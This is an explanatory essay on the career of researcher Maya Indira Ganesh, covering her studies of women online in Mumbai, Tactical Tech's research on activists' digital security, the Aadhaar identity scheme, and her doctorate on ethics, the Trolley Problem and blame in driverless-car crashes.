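# Maya Indira Ganesh: her career from digital rights research to the study of AI at Cambridge

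## Who is Maya Indira Ganesh, and how did she begin researching technology?

Maya Indira Ganesh is a researcher and writer on technology and culture at the University of Cambridge, where she studies how people live with artificial intelligence in public places and public life. Before entering academia, she worked for more than a decade for feminist and digital rights organisations, first in India and later in Berlin. Her early research on technology included a study of women in Mumbai who used the internet to flirt, look for husbands and learn things about sex that nobody had taught them.

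The University of Cambridge's *Maya Indira Ganesh* page lists three current roles at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre on AI: associate director for research culture and partnerships, co-director of the Narratives and Justice programme, and senior research fellow. She has two master's degrees. According to GISWatch's *Maya Indira Ganesh* profile, on the site of a report series about internet policy, she took one in applied psychology at Delhi University and the other in media and cultural studies at the University of Sussex. The rest of her career runs roughly like this:

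| Period | Work |
|---|---|
| Mostly before December 2009 | Research and consultancy for non-profits, among them UNICEF India and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network concerned with internet access and rights |
| December 2009 to late 2017 | Tactical Technology Collective (Tactical Tech), a non-profit that helps activists use technology effectively and safely; she became its director of applied research |
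| Until March 2022 | Doctorate at Leuphana University Lüneburg on ethics and the driverless car, part-time at first |
| October 2021 to July 2024 | Assistant teaching professor at Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, co-directing a master's course in AI ethics and society |
| March 2025 | Publication of *Auto-Correct*, the book of the doctorate |

GISWatch gives the month Ganesh joined Tactical Tech but not when she left. The *Maya Indira Ganesh* biography from Junge Akademie, part of a Berlin arts academy, lists eight years at Tactical Tech, in Bangalore and Berlin. The *Maya Indira Ganesh* entry from IPIE, an international panel of researchers on the information environment, dates the end of her activist years to 2017. A departure in late 2017 would fit both accounts. IPIE also dates her doctorate to March 2022, some months after she began teaching at Cambridge.

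Sources differ more on Ganesh's job titles than on her dates. IPIE still lists her as an assistant teaching professor, a post she left in 2024. *Maya Indira Ganesh*, a biography from the Indian arts organisation Khoj, lists her as an "Assistant Research Professor", a title that does not appear on her Cambridge page. Sources also differ on the length of her earlier career. The Cambridge page gives "over a decade", while an older page from the Institute of Continuing Education gives "close to 15 years". The difference may depend on whether her work before APC is counted. The Cambridge page is the safest source on all these points because it comes from her employer and is recent enough to list projects running into 2026.

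Ganesh's early jobs were all connected to digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to the use of digital technology. *EROTICS* (Bhattacharjya, Corrêa and colleagues, 2011) opens with a statement of the idea by Frank La Rue, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression. La Rue argued that the internet had become a key means of exercising free expression and that, because free expression enables other rights, the internet also helps people exercise rights such as education and free association. But these rights can conflict. A government that wants to protect women from online abuse may block websites and monitor users, which takes away some of the women's own free expression and privacy. Ganesh's study in Mumbai examined this problem.

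### Women online in Mumbai

APC ran EROTICS, short for Exploratory Research on Sexuality and the Internet, from June 2008 to June 2011 in Brazil, India, Lebanon, South Africa and the United States. Ganesh did the Indian part with Manjima Bhattacharjya, a sociologist who, like her, had worked as a researcher and activist in the Indian women's movement. They did the fieldwork in November and December 2009, and it continued into Ganesh's first weeks at Tactical Tech. She had been there for well over a year when the report came out.

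All five country teams asked how regulating online content helped or hindered women's use of the internet for sexual expression, health and rights. The question was pressing in India because the government had just amended the Information Technology Act, its main internet law. In June 2009 it used the new provisions to block *Savita Bhabhi*, a cartoon about the sexual adventures of a housewife, while other pornographic sites remained available. Twelve states had also banned sex education in state-run schools. Officials justified such measures as protection, but Bhattacharjya and Ganesh pointed out that there was little evidence of what women did online or what hurt them there.

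The study combined a survey and interviews, and nobody took part in both. Twenty-one postgraduate students from SNDT Women's University gave a questionnaire to 120 women and 30 men aged 18 to 25, all of whom went online at least four times a week. Meanwhile, the two researchers interviewed 32 people for about ninety minutes each, mostly in cafés. They discarded one interview because they suspected the man had given a false identity, which left 27 women and four men aged 18 to 54. A recruitment agency found 15 of the women, and the researchers found the other 12 among bloggers, on queer mailing lists and through their own contacts.

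The researchers acknowledged that their sample was narrow. Their interviewees were middle class or better off, and most had a computer to themselves, in a country where under 4% of people had been online in 2007. The agency recruited through its own networks, so a disproportionate share of its recruits came from a few trading communities. The study can show what kinds of things happened to women online, but not how often they happened to Indian women in general.

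The written survey and the interviews produced different answers about sex. In the survey, hardly anyone admitted to using the internet for anything sexual, and women called such content "immoral" and "unhealthy". In the interviews, women talked easily about pornography, flirting and the revealing photographs they posted of themselves. Part of the difference could be due to the samples, since the interviewees included older women and several activists. But the interviewees also filled in a short form after talking, and on it they were reluctant to disclose things they had described aloud minutes before. This is much stronger evidence that the method mattered, because it compares answers from the same people. Wording probably mattered too, because many respondents did not think of a flirtatious chat or a sexy profile picture as "sex". The researchers recommended that future researchers use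 interviews.

The interviewees had found a good deal of freedom online. Punita, an 18-year-old (all the names are pseudonyms), had searched with a friend for the side effects of emergency contraception, because asking anyone they knew would have set off gossip. Geet, a transgender woman, first read about gender dysphoria in a cybercafé in her late teens, and other people's accounts helped her decide on surgery. Malthi, a 35-year-old housewife, had been lonely through fifteen years of an arranged marriage. For over a year she had been in love with a man she knew only through chat and webcam, and she had started to choose her clothes with care again. Bloggers found other mothers to compare notes with, and queer women found each other at a time when Indian law had only just stopped treating gay sex as a crime.

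The women gained more freedom from being watched than from the rules. Several of the younger women chatted only with men from Mumbai, and the more conservative among them only with men of their own caste, in case a chat led to courtship. Komal, 27, registered on a matrimonial website and gave her father's telephone number so that he would not suspect her of talking to boys. According to the report, such sites did so well partly because they did not challenge caste.

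Ganesh herself gave the fullest account of harm in September 2010, when she presented the results in Vilnius at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. The IGF's *Protecting women's rights* (2010) preserves the talk in live captions, which are a little garbled. One young woman told the researchers that a man had copied her name and picture into a fake profile and listed pornographic films as her favourites. Strangers then rang her to ask what she charged for sex. Another, a journalist in her first job, had accidentally spread a virus through the office. Technicians went through everyone's browsing history and found that she had visited gay websites. Nobody complained about a man in the same office who constantly played online games, but her editor reprimanded her for using the internet for "personal gain" and told her colleagues what she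 had been looking at, and she ended up losing the job.

In the study's most important argument, Ganesh used cases like these to challenge what she called the myth that online danger comes from strangers who prey on women and children. The women described harassment by strangers, but they found it harder to deal with harm from people they knew, such as a boyfriend who might report on them, a cousin who checked their photographs or a colleague with a grudge. Privacy settings do little against someone who already has access. The women also could not easily turn to their families, because a daughter who complained might be told to stay off the internet. Blocking websites and policing cybercafés therefore miss much of the problem, and advice to "tell your parents" can make it worse.

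The interviews don't establish whether strangers or people the women knew posed the greater threat. According to the report's summary, most everyday harassment took place in chat forums, where strangers pestered women with sexual remarks. One woman's worst experience involved a man she had met on a matrimonial site, who threatened to make public what she had told him in private. The interviews do support Ganesh's more careful statement in Vilnius that threats from known people were "as significant as" those from strangers. They also fit what researchers on violence against women had long known about life offline, a parallel Ganesh drew herself.

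The women protected themselves by blocking people and using false names, and they saw it as normal to keep one profile for family and another for friends. The researchers used their remarks to put together a five-step method for finding a date online, which began with checking whether the man's profile had any friends or comments and ended with meeting him in person. Few interviewees wanted the government to protect them. More than nine in ten of the young people in the survey had never heard of the Information Technology Act. Ganesh asked the forum for better evidence and for education about risk, and complained that in days of talk about safety she had hardly heard anyone mention women's freedom.

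She restated both parts of the finding more briefly a few years later, in the Internet Democracy Project's *Women, sexuality and the Internet* (2013). She contrasted the street, where people constantly watch a woman's body and clothes, with an internet where she could move about unobserved, but added "Or so they thought", which questioned whether women really were unobserved online.

### Phones and the poor

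The Mumbai study left out poor and marginalised people, whom most research on technology in India was about. That research belonged largely to the field of ICT (information and communications technology) for development, which asks how computers and phones can lift people out of poverty. Ganesh (2010) criticised the field's approach in *Mobile Love Videos Make me Feel Healthy*, a working paper for the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton. She argued that by treating technology as a tool against poverty and a means to empowerment, the field overlooked the many other things these people did with their phones, such as keeping up with friends and entertaining themselves.

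Ganesh made the case by examining how one community used mobile phones, particularly in relation to sexuality. The institute's summary of her paper identifies the group only as "a specific community". Development agencies counted economic and educational gains, which excluded things like a love video on a phone. But if someone finds pleasure and company through their phone, a programme that treats it only as a channel for lessons or market information is based on a misunderstanding of what the phone is for.

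In the paper, Ganesh also described media technologies as places where people commit violence and abuse, which complicates the work of health and rights campaigners who want to use them. Her larger claim was that people partly make and remake their sexuality through what they watch and share on their phones, rather than just expressing one that is already formed. If that is right, an agency cannot apply a general theory of sexuality to phone users. It has to observe what they do, and she recommended ethnography, the close study of people in their daily lives.

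That argument is a persuasive correction to development research's preoccupation with incomes and schooling. But it concerns what researchers should notice, and one community's habits cannot determine how an agency should divide a limited budget between, say, crop prices and sexual health. The paper also complements the Mumbai study, in which middle-class women looked down on cybercafés as places for "low-class people". Here Ganesh took the pleasures of poorer users as seriously as she had taken those of the middle-class women.

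### Before Tinder

Bhattacharjya later wrote *Intimate City* (2021), a book set in Mumbai about how globalisation and technology changed the sex trade. The title of her interview with The Third Eye, *My book is a pre-Tinder history of the Internet*, is her own description of the book, and the introduction places its story "a short minute before the advent of Tinder". The 2009 interviews come from the same period. Some of their content is plainly out of date, so the study is not a guide to how Indian women meet men now. Women then avoided dating sites as disreputable, and one blogger reckoned that nine in ten users were men. They were leaving Orkut, a social network that no longer exists, for Facebook, which they considered safer and "more classy".

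The study gave only mixed grounds for hope, however. Palash, a writer who had researched Mumbai's first online network for gay men, told the researchers that the internet had changed individual lives but produced very little activism. Marina, a lesbian activist, became much quieter on one mailing list after an argument in which its members, who wanted a place for dating and fun, asked her to limit her political discussions.

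The finding about familiar people has held up better than the one about dating sites. In a recent interview with the writer Shikha Aleya, published by TARSHI, an Indian organisation working on sexuality, Ganesh recalled research from about ten years earlier among queer activists in Nairobi. The activists shared small personal details online to build trust before they met anyone, and they too had to consider that relatives and neighbours might be watching. She said the connection between digital intimacy and sexuality is "fundamentally ambivalent", because the same tools that let people find each other also expose them.

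## What did she research at Tactical Tech?

Tactical Tech works with activists, journalists and human rights defenders. In its early years it mostly encouraged them to use digital tools to expose corruption and violence. It paid more attention to the dangers of these tools after 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how widely governments were monitoring communications. Tactical Tech and Front Line Defenders also publish *Security in a Box*, a free online guide that had 2.7 million visitors a year by 2015.

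Ganesh had been at Tactical Tech for about four years when, according to GISWatch, she began building up its applied research on digital security, privacy and activism in 2014. By 2015 she was signing papers as director of applied research. In 2016 she also started guiding the strategy of Tactical Tech's gender and technology projects. According to Leuphana University's *Maya Ganesh* page, she left in late 2017 to concentrate on her doctorate. Her colleagues carried out some of the best-known research from these years.

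### Why security training faded

Tactical Tech had offered digital security training since 2005. By 2013 it was teaching about 1,500 defenders a year and turning away around 40% of requests for help. Participants praised the courses, but Stephanie Hankey wrote in Tactical Tech's *Reflecting on ten years of practice* that the organisation was increasingly dissatisfied with how few of the techniques they adopted. It therefore ran two studies in 2014 and 2015, one of people who took the training and one of people who gave it.

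In Tactical Tech's *Executive Summary* of the two studies, Hannah Smith credits the research to Becky Kazansky and Carol Waters and names Ganesh only as the person to contact about it. Ganesh led applied research when the studies came out, so she presumably oversaw them, but there is no sign that she did the interviews or wrote up the findings. Tactical Tech conceived both projects in 2013, before she moved to applied research.

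The first study involved 60 people over 18 months. It began with 13 pilot interviews with defenders from different parts of the world, who talked about tapped phones and hacked computers. The researchers then trained three groups in three countries: an environmental and rights organisation, a network concerned with technology and development, and a network of women's and LGBTQI rights activists. They surveyed them two and four months later and interviewed some of them again. The delay mattered because trainers knew that people tended to drop what they had learned some months after a course.

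The main reason was that security depends on other people. An encrypted chat requires both people to use the same program, and usually only a few members of an organisation had attended a course. Kazansky, in *Privacy, Responsibility, and Human Rights Activism*, described activists who mastered difficult programs and then had nobody to use them with. To benefit, they had to persuade and teach their colleagues on top of their normal work. Participants were better at keeping up practices that needed no partner, such as storing passwords in KeePass, which fits this explanation.

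The tools also confused people. Participants heard contradictory claims about which chat applications were secure, and some did not know they had to keep updating their antivirus software. The trainers taught in English, which was not the first language of most participants. Even good English was not enough, because the trainers explained technical ideas through metaphors that meant little locally. Some local languages had no direct equivalent for "encryption" or "surveillance", so people might not understand a program's menus even in translation.

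Kazansky's article follows 16 women's and LGBTQI rights activists in a country she does not name. They had organised openly on Facebook under their own names. Then someone threatened to bomb one group's office, and nationalists assaulted several activists at a protest. Harassers also used the activists' personal photographs from Facebook in smear videos. The activists had restricted who could see the pictures, but Facebook had changed its settings and made the pictures visible again.

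About a year before the attacks, one of these activists had heard at a security training that he should keep a record of threats. He saw no use for the advice then, and he deleted the threats he received so that his colleagues would not worry. After the attacks, he led the network in recording incidents together. His case suggests that a single course can fail because it comes before people feel they need it. Better training also could not have stopped Facebook from changing its settings. Kazansky argued that companies and governments had pushed the work of protection onto the people least able to do it.

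For the second study, the researcher interviewed 23 trainers in 2014, mostly for about ninety minutes each. Nearly all of them said they rarely or never taught people from a single organisation together, although they would have liked to. They also had little faith in end-of-course surveys, which they use because participants are hard to reach once they have gone home. The results are almost always glowing, which the trainers put down to "gratitude bias", meaning that participants who have just received help are reluctant to criticise it. A survey on the last day also comes too early to show whether anyone will still be using the tools in three months. Ganesh had already seen in Mumbai that written forms can miss a lot.

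Hankey concluded that security training given once, or to individuals, "rarely works", and that people need to learn within their own communities. This is plausible, but the studies did not test it directly, because they did not compare people who trained with their colleagues to people who trained alone. The three groups in the first study had plenty of trouble even though they trained together, and Hankey called that study a snapshot. The numbers are also uncertain. Kazansky's article mentions 40 participants in four countries, though it may cover a different part of the project.

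Another weakness is that Tactical Tech was studying its own training. The surveys after two and four months solved the problem of timing, but participants were still describing their habits to the organisation that had taught them, so gratitude may have affected those answers too. Many of the trainers had worked with Tactical Tech, though the researcher deliberately included some who had not. The organisation also had an interest in one of its main recommendations, more long-term funding for training. But it had little to gain from reporting that its popular courses often failed to change what people did, which makes that finding easier to believe.

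Many of the same problems remained ten years later. For *Use of digital security tools by human rights defenders in African contexts*, Ilori (2025) surveyed 41 defenders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya, Senegal and Zimbabwe, and the developers of 11 security tools. HURIDOCS, an organisation that supports human rights groups with technology, hosted the project. About 65% of the defenders believed that the state was watching them, and only 20% (about eight people) had advanced security skills. The defenders found many tools too complicated, and few of their peers used them. They asked for tools in local languages and for regular training. Some had more basic problems, such as expensive mobile data, power cuts and old phones that could not safely run secure applications.

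All ten Kenyan defenders said that politics had become more repressive since a new government took office in 2022. One had replaced a phone because of tapping. The developers were keen to help, but Ilori reported in *How human rights defenders are faring with digital security tools* that more than 60% of the defenders had never dealt with one. He warned that such a small sample cannot represent Africa as a whole. The survey also cannot show whether training has improved since 2015, because he surveyed different people in different places. But his findings make it unlikely that the obstacles Kazansky described were peculiar to the groups she studied.

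### Do no harm

Research on activists can itself put them in danger. Ganesh, Kazansky and their colleague Jeff Deutch discussed this in *Tensions and frictions in researching activists' digital security and privacy practices*, a short 2015 paper for a symposium on privacy technology. They took the principle of "do no harm" from writing on humanitarian aid. This principle starts from the fact that outsiders change the situations they enter, even when they mean well. Tactical Tech had learned this in Ethiopia, where the authorities arrested the Zone 9 bloggers. *Security in a Box* came up in their case, so a guide meant to protect activists could evidently also be used against them.

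Their most useful example is an ordinary interview in which an activist describes a habit that the interviewer knows is unsafe. If the interviewer corrects it, the activist's later answers may repeat the advice instead of showing what activists do on their own. If the interviewer keeps quiet, the activist carries on taking the risk. The same problem arises when an activist fears something that isn't a real threat, because reassuring them would also influence their answers.

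Tactical Tech's reputation made the choice harder, because people expected its staff to help them. An academic partner on one project asked the researchers not even to mention that they offered training, in case it influenced the respondents or looked like payment for an interview. In a study in an African country, the researchers compromised by using the interviews only to collect information and giving people advice and materials after the research ended.

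That is a sensible compromise when the risk is small, but it is hard to defend when someone is in immediate danger, and the paper has no rule for deciding between the two. Ganesh and colleagues suggested that, where possible, researchers should plan to help participants as part of the study, as Tactical Tech did when it trained the three groups. Researchers then don't have to withhold advice, but they learn less about what people would have done without it.

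Publishing the results is also difficult, because campaigners against surveillance need detailed stories of the harm it does, and those details can identify the people in them. To protect people, the researchers in the training study described experiences that at least two groups had in common, and Kazansky removed names and places from her article. Withholding these details seems justified given what had happened to some of these activists, but it means that readers cannot check much of the evidence and have to rely heavily on trust in Tactical Tech.

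### The dangers of openness

Ganesh was the lead author of the next study, on technology meant to make governments more open. At the time, aid agencies were paying for websites and applications that let citizens follow what officials did and report problems. Earlier research had found that most users were educated, middle-class men. In *Privacy, anonymity, visibility*, Ganesh, Deutch and Schulte (2016) asked why marginalised people did not use these tools even when they had phones or computers, and whether a lack of privacy was part of the reason.

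The researchers interviewed 37 people: LGBTQ activists in Nairobi and housing activists from poor black and mixed-race communities in Johannesburg. They deliberately chose people who did not actively use such applications. The Communication Initiative's *Privacy, Anonymity, Visibility*, a summary of the report, describes their findings.

The Nairobi activists faced assault, eviction, blackmail and public shaming if the wrong person found out about them. But they also needed some visibility, because they went online to find support and be heard. An application that collects users' real names, or runs on a commercial platform with little privacy, may expose them to a risk that a more secure user would hardly notice. The report describes two local projects, Utunzi and Speak Out, whose founders had tried to account for this problem.

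Activists in Johannesburg had somewhat different difficulties. Police monitored them and used force at protests, and they feared similar treatment online. They also mentioned the cost of getting online, the languages that applications used and their own lack of digital skills. Many did not trust the people running a platform to keep their information safe, or doubted that a complaint would change anything. Even those who got the information they needed often did not know how to raise it with officials.

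Ganesh and her colleagues argued for "selective transparency", meaning that the people at risk should be able to limit what others can see of them. Making All Voices Count, the programme that commissioned the study, existed to promote open government. The conclusion was awkward for the programme, but the two aims are compatible, because a city can publish its housing budget without publishing the names of the people who complain about it. The argument is strongest where it separates openness about the state from exposure of the citizen, which enthusiasts for transparency had tended to treat as the same thing.

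The study is less convincing about why people did not use the applications. The researchers chose only non-users, so they could not compare them with similar people who used the applications. Cost and distrust might be just as common among users. The Johannesburg interviews also suggest that privacy was only one problem among several, and that better protection would achieve little if officials ignored complaints. With 37 interviews across two very different communities, the researchers could identify reasons for not using the applications but not which mattered most.

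Ganesh and Hannah Smith returned to Nairobi in 2015 to present the Kenyan findings. A Kenyan activist who attended praised them for this in a blog post, *Technivism and a Random Paragraph About Shoes* (2015), saying that researchers often promised to report back and never did. She wished more of the people in the study had been there. She also came away thinking that developers should do more for people with basic phones instead of always designing for newer ones. The visit put "do no harm" into practice, although the low turnout meant that few of the people studied had a chance to challenge the findings.

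### Latin America and Aadhaar

Pro-choice activists in Latin America and the Caribbean faced the same choice between being visible and being safe. *Women's Bodies on Digital Battlefields*, by Alexandra Hache and Mayeli Sanchez Martinez, reports on an 18-month study of attacks on these activists, including how they relied on personal networks for support and balanced visibility with anonymity. The study grew out of Tactical Tech's gender and technology institutes, training events held in the region in 2016 and 2017. Ganesh was helping to direct the organisation's gender projects by then, but Hache and Sanchez Martinez developed and conducted the research.

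Ganesh's own last work from this period was an essay, *Technologies of Identity in Digital India*, which Tactical Tech published around the time she left in 2017. It is about Aadhaar, India's national identity scheme, which gives each person a 12-digit number linked to fingerprints and iris scans. The government promoted it as a way to reduce welfare fraud and make everyday paperwork easier. Registration was officially voluntary, but landlords and phone companies were increasingly asking for the number.

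Ganesh argued that Aadhaar could tie people to identities they wanted to escape, even though the government said it did not record caste or religion. She relied on the lawyer Usha Ramanathan, who pointed out that women leaving prostitution and people leaving manual scavenging, the cleaning of human waste by hand, needed a number to receive official help. Receiving that help then connected the number to the past they were trying to leave. The point is convincing, and it holds even if no one misuses the fingerprints.

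The essay also covers companies that used Aadhaar or social media to decide whom to trust. Ganesh interviewed an employee of Lenddo, a credit-scoring company, who said the company collected at least 17,000 pieces of data for every application. She also retold a newspaper story about EarlySalary, a lender that turned down a woman who qualified for a loan. Its software had inferred from her location, social media and bank statements that she wanted the money for her boyfriend, whom the company had already rejected. Both had agreed to share their data when they installed the app, which shows how little protection such consent gives.

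Ganesh connected all this with the death of Rohith Vemula, a doctoral student who campaigned against caste discrimination and killed himself in January 2016, after officials withheld his scholarship. She saw caste, biometrics and credit scores as "forms of power masquerading as knowledge about people". The comparison is illuminating, but her account of Vemula's case involved neither Aadhaar nor credit scoring. She also admitted that any effect of such scoring on free speech was still speculative. There is much better evidence for her narrower claim that software was already judging people by their relationships and online habits, often without their understanding how.

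## What did her doctorate argue about ethics and driverless cars?

In her doctorate, Ganesh argued that attempts to build an ethical driverless car were changing what people meant by ethics, which researchers had begun to treat as something a machine could calculate. Meanwhile, real crashes raised questions about who does the work of driving and who takes the blame when it goes wrong.

The project began over breakfast in Hamburg on 1 January 2015, when her friend Nishant Shah suggested that she take a doctorate at Leuphana. In her thesis, *The ethical apparatus*, Ganesh (2021) recalled that she was restless and wanted a different kind of career. Martin Warnke supervised her. She worked part-time until she left Tactical Tech, and later held a fellowship at MECS, an institute for advanced study at Leuphana. She submitted the thesis in June 2021 and, according to the university's record, defended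 it on 17 March 2022 with Shah as one of the three examiners. The book based on the thesis, *Auto-Correct*, came out in March 2025, although the publisher's page gives the year as 2024.

For her fieldwork, Ganesh interviewed 20 experts from Germany, India and the United States, in fields such as law, robotics and car engineering. She also interviewed two Tesla owners, took part in two workshops with engineers, and spent two years in regular discussions with a futurologist at a German carmaker. She did not use a fixed list of questions, and warned that the interviews were not all equivalent. The interviews are useful for tracing how an idea spread among experts, but not for estimating how many believed it.

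Ganesh listed Daimler as one of twelve institutions that supported her research directly or indirectly between 2016 and 2020. The support ranged from travel costs to consultancy contracts and fellowships, but she did not give amounts. She also thanked two members of Daimler's futures research group for including her in their work. Her harshest examples come from Tesla and Uber, but the fatal crashes she studied involved those companies' cars, so this is weak evidence that the money influenced her.

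### From the trolley to the Moral Machine

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the Trolley Problem in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and its driver can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Foot was writing about abortion, and she used such cases to separate what people intend from what they only foresee. In another, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him. The explorers trapped inside could blast him out with a stick of dynamite, and they might claim that they only meant to clear the way, not to kill him. In Ganesh's reading, the ethics lay in arguing about the case and finding reasons, and Foot was not trying to supply answers.

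Patrick Lin, a philosopher in California, adapted the problem to cars. In his version, heavy objects begin to fall off a truck in front of a driverless car, which can swerve into a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, but hitting him would punish him for being careful. Jason Millar, an engineer who became a philosopher, imagined a car that must either hit a child at the entrance to a tunnel or kill its passenger.

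Lin told Ganesh by email that it was "technically true" that he had been the first to connect the Trolley Problem explicitly to driverless cars. Millar remembered so many requests from journalists that he, Lin and a third researcher, Noah Goodall, had to share them. Both philosophers said they wanted to make engineers think, not to write rules for cars. But the problem became a popular shorthand for the whole subject.

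Lin defended the thought experiment by comparing it to laboratory experiments, which also set up artificial conditions. Ganesh objected that science is a collective and accountable activity, while a thought experiment is a way of reflecting. Lin's argument is stronger here, because his helmet example isolates a real question about fairness. Ganesh made a stronger argument when she drew on Heather Roff, who pointed out that a car makes a long series of small decisions based on probabilities, rather than one decision at a fork in the road, and that the earlier decisions may matter more than the last.

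Lin's puzzle appealed to researchers in machine ethics, the project of building machines that make ethical decisions themselves. These researchers must choose which values a machine should follow and find a way to encode them. One approach is to write rules in advance, but the rules may not fit a situation that nobody foresaw. Another is to let the machine learn from what people do or say, but it may also learn their prejudices. Etzioni and Etzioni, for example, proposed an "ethics bot" that would infer people's values from things like their thermostat settings and could eventually guide their cars. Ganesh accepted that this might work for heating a house but doubted that it could work for a city, where people disagree about what matters and one person's choice can endanger another.

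Players of the Moral Machine, an online game from the MIT Media Lab, saw 13 scenarios in which a driverless car's brakes had failed and chose whom it should spare. The possible victims included cats and dogs as well as passengers and pedestrians, some of whom were crossing illegally. The people differed in age, sex, fitness and social status. By Ganesh's account, about three million people in 233 countries and territories gave 39.6 million answers. They generally preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though the preferences varied between countries.

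Ganesh thought that this game changed the task, because a player of the Moral Machine only has to click, while a person thinking about Foot's trolley has to find reasons that others can challenge. If engineers used the totals to train a model, a car could rank the people around it and distribute the risk accordingly, without anyone having reasoned about those people. In *Entanglement*, an article from early in the doctorate, Ganesh (2017) had already described this as a move from ethics as values or reasoning to ethics as statistics. She added that treating the car as a moral individual draws attention away from the organisations and laws behind it.

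Applying the public's preferences would also be difficult in practice, because a car would have to tell a doctor from a thief or recognise that a pedestrian was pregnant. Ganesh pointed out that the cars in real crashes had failed at much simpler tasks.

Awad and colleagues, the researchers behind the game, described a more modest purpose. They published the results in *Nature* in 2018 and wanted "a global conversation" in which people could tell companies and policymakers what they preferred. They acknowledged that the players had selected themselves. Asking the public for its views before officials write rules is a normal part of politics and does not hand the decision to a machine, so Ganesh's criticism is too strong for this use of the data. It fits other work by members of the group much better, such as that of Kim and colleagues, who wanted to model how people resolve moral dilemmas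 so that a driverless car could do the same.

Bonnefon and colleagues, from the same group, also had a good answer to the complaint about statistics. They conceded that trolley cases were unrealistic but argued that they represented a real dilemma spread across large numbers of journeys. Suppose a car gives cyclists more room by driving closer to oncoming traffic. This hardly matters on any one trip, but over millions of trips it affects who gets hurt, whether or not anybody calculates it. Measuring the risk can expose a moral choice that engineers would otherwise make without noticing. Ganesh did not really answer this argument, but she was right that a poll can't settle the choice, since a majority may be happy to put a minority in danger.

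Her larger claim, that statistics are replacing moral reasoning, remains a prediction. She acknowledged that nobody had based an actual proposal for a car's ethics on the Moral Machine, and that much of the industry had ignored the Trolley Problem. The book's first chapter, *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (ArtEZ Press), nevertheless predicts that statistical analysis "will replace human moral conflict resolution". The same chapter calls the ethics of autonomous driving a "short-lived discourse", and it seems unlikely that a debate that faded so quickly changed ethics much. Her more limited claim, that the Trolley Problem narrowed academic discussion of ethics and technology, is more plausible.

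In that chapter, Ganesh also extended the argument to language models. She supported training them not to give racist or misogynist answers, but cited Google's Gemini as a warning, because it produced pictures of Black Nazis and a female pope after its developers tried to correct for bias. The thesis treats machine ethics and "value alignment" as the same thing, while the book calls them related. The book's wording is better, because an AI system can fail to do what people want in many situations that involve no moral dilemma.

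### The ethical apparatus

Ganesh used the term "ethical apparatus" for the mix of devices, measures, institutions and language through which the driverless car shapes what counts as ethical and autonomous. She combined two earlier uses of the word "apparatus". The French philosopher Michel Foucault used it for a network of institutions, laws, scientific statements and moral claims that forms in response to an urgent need. The American theorist Karen Barad used it for measuring devices, which Barad argues help to produce what they measure. For example, a scale that stops at 100 can't register 101, and finding out why it stops there requires looking at who built it and for what purpose.

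According to Leuphana University, Ganesh used her MECS fellowship to study tests of machine intelligence. One example is California's "disengagement" reports, in which companies testing driverless cars must state how often a car leaves autonomous mode, including when a human has to take over. A company can lower this figure, and so make its cars look more autonomous, by testing on empty highways instead of crowded streets. Another example is the widely used scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers, which runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a human could. The scale makes full autonomy look like the natural end of a steady progression.

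Thinking of measures as part of an apparatus is useful because it makes people ask what a number leaves out. It is harder to test as a theory, because Ganesh included thought experiments, films, engineers, safety statistics and Elon Musk's publicity in the apparatus, and it is difficult to think of anything about driverless cars that she would have to exclude. The concept can show that these things are connected, but it is little help in working out which of them had the most influence.

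### The crash in Florida

Ganesh's second case was about crashes. She named the chapter "The Ironies of Autonomy" after a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, and published a version of the chapter as an article in 2020. Bainbridge noticed that engineers install an automatic system because it does a job better than the human operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator gets bored and loses practice, but has to take over when the job becomes too difficult for the machine.

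In May 2016, a man in Florida was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a setting in which the car steers and brakes by itself but the driver must stay ready to intervene. The software misidentified the white side of a truck's trailer as sky, and the car drove into it and killed him. He died because he wasn't paying attention, although not having to pay attention was part of Autopilot's appeal. Ganesh wrote that he had not responded to alerts and in the end had only three seconds to act.

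She described the crash as a faulty handover between car and driver. This doesn't quite fit her account of the software's mistake, because software that mistook the truck for sky would not have warned the driver about it. The alerts that Tesla described in its statement after the crash were reminders to keep both hands on the wheel. If her account is right, the car never handed over the problem, and the driver had to discover it for himself. That makes Bainbridge's irony worse, since the driver was supervising a machine that did not detect its own error.

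Tesla's statement stressed that before drivers could switch on Autopilot, they had to accept that they remained in control and responsible. Ganesh compared this with the history of aviation, where investigators have tended to "praise the machine and punish the human", a phrase she took from Elish and Hwang. She also drew on Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. NASA had known for more than a year that certain seals could fail in cold weather, but the warning went unheeded as engineers and managers gradually accepted more risk. If Tesla's software, its publicity and its customer all contributed to the Florida crash, an inquiry that examines only the customer's actions will miss most of the causes.

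In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona failed to identify a woman who was pushing her bicycle across the road, and killed her. The test driver had looked at her phone 23 times in the previous three minutes. The driver was plainly at fault, but investigators also criticised Uber's safety procedures, and Arizona had relaxed its rules to attract such companies. Prosecutors charged only the driver. Ganesh used Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the driver's position, because the nearest human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash.

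This habit also affects the case for driverless cars. The American road safety agency had attributed 94% of crashes to human error, and supporters of the technology often repeated the figure. Ganesh noted that such a figure depends on how investigators assign responsibility. If they usually look no further than the driver, it will exaggerate how many crashes a machine could prevent. Her point does not show that human drivers are safe, and she did not calculate a better number.

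Ganesh drew a milder example from a Tesla test drive near Philadelphia. The driver, a doctor who hoped to use her commute for other things, found that gripping the wheel too tightly switched Autopilot off. When the car did something she didn't expect, she grabbed the wheel and switched it off again. "It's like you have to learn to drive all over again!" she said, while the salesman told her to let Autopilot do its job.

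The apparently independent car also relies on distant people whom its passengers never meet. Ganesh borrowed the word "heteromation" from Ekbia and Nardi, who use it for systems that depend on low-paid or unpaid human labour at their margins. Before a car's software can recognise a pedestrian, people have to label pedestrians in a great many images. Companies hire workers in low-income countries to label images, and internet users do some of this work for free when they pick out storefronts in an online security check.

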